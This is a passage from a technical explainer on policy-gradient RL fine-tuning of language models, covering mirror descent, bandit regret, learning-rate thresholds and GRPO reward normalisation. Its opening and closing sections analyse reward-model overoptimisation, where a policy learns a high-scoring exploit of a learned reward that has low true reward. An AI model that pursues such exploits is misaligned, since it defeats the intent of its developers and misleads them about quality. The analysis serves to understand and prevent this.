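Developers often keep the reference fixed to limit overoptimisation, and resets remove that limit. In the earlier example, a rare exploit has the highest learned reward but a low true reward. Exact mirror descent with $\eta=1$ raises the average true reward to 0.70 after six stages. After 15 stages the exploit becomes more probable than the decent response, and the average true reward then falls towards 0.2.

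Plain policy gradient took several thousand time units to reach the same point. Stages and time units aren't directly comparable, but a low starting probability delays mirror descent much less than it delays policy gradient. An algorithm that preserves coverage of the highest-scoring responses will preserve it both for good answers and for exploits of the reward model.

Stopping after a few stages would avoid the problem in this example, but a developer would need some measure of the true reward to know when to stop. Another option is to tighten the constraint only when the policy's responses get worse. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) does this with a reference model that makes minimal corrections to those responses. It reports stable training and substantially higher rewards on dialogue and code than with a fixed reference.

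## Sampled gradients, step sizes and normalised rewards

Developers estimate the gradient from a handful of responses per prompt. Suppose a policy gives a correct response with probability 0.001, and a checker assigns a reward of 1 to correct responses and 0 to all others. A group of 16 responses contains a correct one about 1.6% of the time. When a group contains none, the estimated REINFORCE gradient is zero, as Huang and colleagues point out, and the policy doesn't change.

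The estimate is still right on average. The exact gradient for the correct response's score is about 0.001. About 1.6% of groups have one success, and each of these gives an estimate of about 1/16, so the average is also about 0.001. With a small learning rate, these rare updates together follow roughly the same path as exact gradients. For a tabular policy with two responses, the correct response reaches a probability of one half after 506 time units on that path, or about 5,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and one response per step.

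A larger learning rate can reduce the number of samples needed. At a learning rate of 3.5, a single update on the first correct response raises its probability from 0.1% to 52%, and the policy takes 1,000 attempts on average to draw that response. Hardly any method could do better, since it must sample a correct response before it can learn from one. Such a large step is safe here because the wrong response earns a reward of 0, so drawing it never reinforces it.

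### Unlucky draws

Suppose the two responses earn rewards of 1 and 0.9 and start out equally likely, and the learning rate is 10 with no baseline. Half the time, the policy draws the worse response first. That response's score then rises by 4.5 and the other's falls by 4.5, which leaves the better response with a probability of 0.012%. Every further draw of the worse response widens the gap a little. By an approximate calculation, the policy then has an even chance of going another 120 million draws without producing the better response.

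Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the exact gradient, but it does change sampled gradients. If we subtract 0.95 from both rewards, every draw moves the policy in the right direction. The group mean in GRPO has the same effect here, because it lies between the two rewards unless all the responses in the group are the same, in which case the update is zero. A baseline helps less when a mediocre response beats the current average, or when the same response earns different rewards on different draws.

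Theorists model such problems as bandits, with one prompt and $K$ possible responses, each of which earns a random reward with a fixed mean. They usually measure regret, the total reward lost during training compared with always giving the best response. If regret after $T$ steps grows like $\log T$, the average shortfall per step shrinks like $\log T/T$, but if regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average shortfall doesn't shrink.

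### Convergence at any constant learning rate

*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proves that sampled policy gradient converges to the best response with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The theorem covers tabular policies, bounded rewards and one sampled response per step, and assumes no two responses have the same mean reward.

The proof relies on a limit to how quickly the policy can concentrate on one response. Even if it drew the same response every time, the total probability of the others would fall no faster than in proportion to $1/t$. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the better response's probability after $t$ draws of the worse one is about $1/(8{,}100+18t)$. The sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite, so the policy is certain to draw the better response eventually. The rest of the proof considers the responses that the policy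 draws infinitely often. It shows that the worst of them must keep losing probability, then the next worst, until only the best one remains.

Natural policy gradient speeds up training with exact gradients by cancelling the factor $\pi(y)$, but with sampled gradients it can get stuck on a worse response. Its one-sample update divides the reward by the probability of the response drawn. If the policy keeps drawing the same response, that response's score rises by a roughly constant amount each time, and the probability of drawing any alternative shrinks exponentially. These shrinking probabilities have a finite sum, so the policy may never draw an alternative again. With rewards of 1 and 0.9, equal starting probabilities and a learning rate of 1, the chance that the policy never draws the better response is about 39%.

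*Small steps no more* recounts that Mei, Dai, Xiao, Szepesvári and Schuurmans identified this failure in 2021. They found that natural policy gradient, and a version of policy gradient that divides the gradient by its length, can both converge to a suboptimal response when they use sampled gradients and a constant learning rate. The methods that are fastest with exact gradients are therefore less reliable than slower methods when gradients are sampled, unless a developer adds a fix such as a well-chosen baseline.

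Plain policy gradient's average shortfall is guaranteed to shrink like $\ln T/T$ eventually, but the theorem doesn't bound how long the policy takes to reach that stage. One simulation used four responses with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. All the runs at learning rates of 1 and 10 converged, but one run at 100 and three at 1,000 were still stuck at the end. Most of the other runs at these high rates ended closer to the optimum than the runs at lower rates did.

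*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported that the shortfall shrinks like $1/t$ at a small constant learning rate, as it does with exact gradients. For the four-response simulation, the paper's condition allows a learning rate of at most 0.00007. Later work found a flaw in the argument, and Lattimore expects a corrected proof to give regret that grows like a power of $\log T$.

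### How small the learning rate must be

With two responses, the learning rate threshold for fast learning is about equal to the gap $\Delta$ between their mean rewards. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proves this for rewards between −1 and 1. If the learning rate $\eta$ is slightly below the threshold or lower, regret over $T$ steps is at most about $\log(T)/(2\eta)$ plus a constant. Above the threshold, regret on some problems is at least about $T^{1-\Delta/\eta}$.

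A continuous-time approximation explains the threshold. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, replaces the separate steps with a continuous random process. If rewards have a variance of 1 and the better response has probability $p$, the difference between the two scores rises on average by $2\eta\Delta\,p(1-p)$ per unit of time, and its variance grows by $4\eta^2p(1-p)$. The ratio of the two is the same for every $p$. By a standard result on random walks with drift, the chance that the better response's odds ever fall to $1/M$ of their starting value is then

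$$M^{-\Delta/\eta}.$$

Recovering from such a fall takes time roughly proportional to $M$, so falls of this size add about $M^{1-\Delta/\eta}$ to the expected regret. If $\eta<\Delta$, this contribution shrinks as $M$ grows, and large falls are too rare to matter. If $\eta>\Delta$, the contribution grows with $M$, and the worst runs dominate the expected regret.

Baudry and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each of four learning rates, with a gap of 0.1 and rewards of 1 or −1. They counted the runs that, after 20,000 steps, had lost more reward than a policy that never learns. The last column of the table comes from the formula and measures a different kind of failure, but it rises similarly.

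| Learning rate | Runs worse than no learning | Chance that the odds ever fall a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 25% |

Averaging over 16 responses per step divides the gradient's variance by 16, so by the same calculation the learning rate can be 16 times as high. Training then takes a sixteenth as many steps but uses the same total number of responses.

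A developer rarely knows the gap $\Delta$. For two responses, Baudry and colleagues show that a learning rate of $\eta=\sqrt{\log(T)/T}$ keeps regret over $T$ steps below about $\sqrt{T\log T}$ for any gap. For 20,000 steps, this learning rate is 0.022.

### More than two responses

Baudry and colleagues prove that logarithmic regret on every problem requires the learning rate $\eta$ to shrink at least as fast as $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of responses. The best response's score changes in the same way whether it competes with one response or with many identical ones, so its lead grows just as fast when the policy has far more alternatives to try. The policy can then settle on a response before it has tried the alternatives enough.

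Lattimore found a more severe problem when two good responses are close together and all the others are bad. Suppose the best response is better than the runner-up by $\Delta$ and better than everything else by 1. At first, the scores of both good responses rise quickly while those of the bad ones fall. The score of the more common good response rises faster, so any lead grows. The signal and the noise in the difference between the two scores both grow exponentially, in proportion to $2\Delta$ and $\sqrt\eta$ respectively. If $\sqrt\eta$ is well above $\Delta$, which response gets ahead depends mainly on noise. By the time the bad responses have become rare, the policy gives one of the good responses almost every time, and there is a sizeable chance that it is the worse of the two.

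With exact gradients and equal starting probabilities, the best response would remain the most probable throughout training. With noisy gradients, regret on this problem grows in proportion to $T$ unless the learning rate $\eta$ is of order $\Delta^2$ or smaller. For a gap $\Delta$ of 0.01, this means a learning rate of around 0.0001 or smaller. The proof requires the number of responses to grow with $\log(T/\Delta)$, and simulations suggest that three responses are not enough.

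In the discrete-time setting, Lattimore proves that a sufficiently small learning rate avoids the problem. If $\eta\le\Delta^2/(120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(KT))$, where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the gap between the best and worst responses, then regret is of order $K\log K\log T/\eta$. With ten responses, gaps from 0.1 to 1 and a million steps, the largest permitted learning rate is about $5\times10^{-6}$. Even without its constant factor, the regret bound is then about 60 million, although the largest possible regret over a million steps is one million. The bound falls below the largest possible regret only at around 100 million steps.

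*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves logarithmic regret for much higher learning rates, up to about $\Delta/K$. This is compatible with the requirement that $\eta$ be of order $\Delta^2$, because the bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with $K$, and the hard problem needs enough responses to make that constant as large as a power of $T$. For the same ten responses, the constant is about $4\times10^{14}$. Jia and Ouyang also prove convergence at any constant learning rate in continuous time, but they note that this doesn't imply logarithmic expected regret, because a few very unlucky runs can dominate the average.

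| Result | Learning rate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| *Small steps no more* | Any constant | Converges, but only in the limit |
| Baudry and colleagues, two responses | Below about $\Delta$ | Logarithmic regret for every $T$ |
| Baudry and colleagues, equally bad alternatives | Below about $2\Delta/(K+2)$ | Logarithmic regret for every $T$ |
| Lattimore | Up to $\Delta^2/(120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(KT))$ | Regret of order $K\log K\log T/\eta$ for a chosen $T$ |
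| Jia and Ouyang | Up to about $\Delta/K$ | Logarithmic regret for every $T$, with a constant exponential in $K$ |

Small steps matter most early in training. Both Lattimore and *Small steps no more* suggest raising the learning rate over time, because it is hard to push a policy away from the best response once it has found it. However, it is difficult to tell when a policy has reached that point.

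None of these thresholds gives a usable learning rate for a language model. Most of the finite-time results start from equal probabilities, and with $10^{470}$ responses a learning rate of $\Delta/K$ would leave the policy where it started. The noise is also different, because a checker or a reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so the randomness comes mainly from which responses the policy draws. Rewards become noisy again if we treat a whole approach to a problem as one option, since a good first step may then earn 1 or 0 depending on how the policy finishes. A few bad finishes can make the policy stop choosing that step. Lin and colleagues obtain similar results for shared features, under their conditions on the features, but again either the learning rate is tiny or the guarantee holds only in the limit.

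### Multiplying the rewards

Without a KL penalty, a plain policy-gradient step depends on the reward and the learning rate only through their product, so multiplying every reward by $c$ is the same as multiplying the learning rate by $c$. Razin and colleagues note that it also multiplies reward variance by $c^2$. Each response still carries no more information than before, because the average of the sampled gradient and its noise both grow by the factor $c$, so the larger variance is not the easy escape from slow training that it appears to be.

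Whether scaling up the rewards helps depends on why their variance is low. The two prompts discussed earlier both have a reward variance of 0.001. The first has two equally common responses whose rewards differ by 0.063. Nearly every group of 16 contains both responses, and multiplying the rewards by ten makes the prompt improve about ten times as fast. On the second prompt, only a response with probability 0.001 earns a reward of 1. Multiplying the rewards by ten gives each success ten times the effect, but successes are as rare as before.

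A single factor also has to suit every prompt. One large enough for the first prompt may cause erratic jumps on prompts where rewards already differ widely.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO chooses a separate factor for each prompt by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. For a very large group, this turns the average update into $\nabla\bar r/\sqrt V$, where $\bar r$ is the expected reward and $V$ the reward variance. For a pass-or-fail reward with success probability $p$,

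$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

GRPO with large groups therefore climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. This function is much steeper near 0 and 1. With two responses and a tabular policy, the score difference now grows at rate $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the time to climb from $p_0$ to one half is

$$T=\frac{1-2p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}.$$

For small $p_0$ this is about $1/\sqrt{p_0}$, compared with $1/(2p_0)$ for the ordinary gradient. The minimum time derived from reward variance doesn't apply, because it assumes training follows the gradient of expected reward.

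Real groups are much smaller. If one response in a group of 16 succeeds, GRPO gives it a weight of 3.9, about four times its weight without the division. If none succeeds, there is nothing to divide. Following the average update with a small learning rate, the times to reach one half are:

| Starting probability | Ordinary gradient | GRPO, groups of 16 | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
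| 1% | 54 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 134 | 32 |
| 0.0001% | 500,000 | 129,000 | 1,000 |

When successes are much rarer than one in 16, the division has about the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by four, so a response that is a tenth as likely still takes ten times as long to learn. Getting the full benefit of the division requires groups large enough to contain several successes, which means millions of responses per group when the probability of success is 0.0001%.

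The division doesn't remove plateaus or coverage collapse either. With one prompt, very large groups and no KL penalty, it changes how fast the policy moves but not its path, so the best response becomes just as rare as it would under exact policy gradient. The policy escapes the plateau sooner, in a time proportional to $1/\sqrt p$ instead of $1/p$, but this is still exponentially long if $p$ is exponentially small.

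The effect is symmetric in success and failure. If 15 of 16 responses pass, the one failure gets a weight of −3.9 and each success gets 0.26. This speeds up the last stage of learning. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% takes about 22 time units instead of 452. But if the one failure is a correct answer that the checker wrongly rejected, it still gets a weight of −3.9.

### Small differences in a learned reward

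When an exact checker gives different rewards within a group, the differences contain real information, however rare such groups are. A learned reward almost always differs at least slightly between responses, even when their quality doesn't. Suppose four equally good responses receive learned rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49. GRPO gives them weights of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same weights it would give rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

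Suppose that the rewards on half the prompts have a standard deviation of 0.3 and reflect real differences in quality, while those on the other half have a standard deviation of 0.01 and reflect only the reward model's errors. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the second half's share of the total size of the weights from about 3% to 50%. Drawing more responses averages out sampling errors but doesn't solve this problem, because a reward model that slightly overrates a response will overrate it every time, and the policy will learn to give that response more often.

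The division is useful if the small differences are accurate. With only two responses per prompt, the higher-scoring response gets 1 and the other −1, whatever the size of the difference. A perfectly accurate reward model therefore trains the policy exactly as the true reward would, however low its variance. With any group size, GRPO would also cancel the factor of 0.001 that Razin and colleagues used to give their accurate reward a low variance, apart from the effect of the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

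Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty, relative to the reward, on prompts where the reward model's scores differ least. GRPO usually adds the penalty separately, after normalising the rewards, so the division doesn't rescale it. On a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01, the penalty becomes a hundred times weaker relative to the reward.

In one example, the starting policy is equally likely to give two responses whose learned rewards differ by 0.02, and it is also the reference for a penalty with coefficient 0.05. Without division by the standard deviation, the policy settles at a 60% chance of giving the higher-scoring response. With the division and very large groups, that chance approaches 100%. This happens because the standard deviation shrinks along with the reward gradient as the policy becomes more certain, so the normalised reward gradient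 always exceeds the penalty gradient. Groups of 16 lead to practically the same result. With the division, the size of the reward gap makes no difference, so an error of 0.0001 in the learned reward would be enough to make the policy favour one response almost every time.
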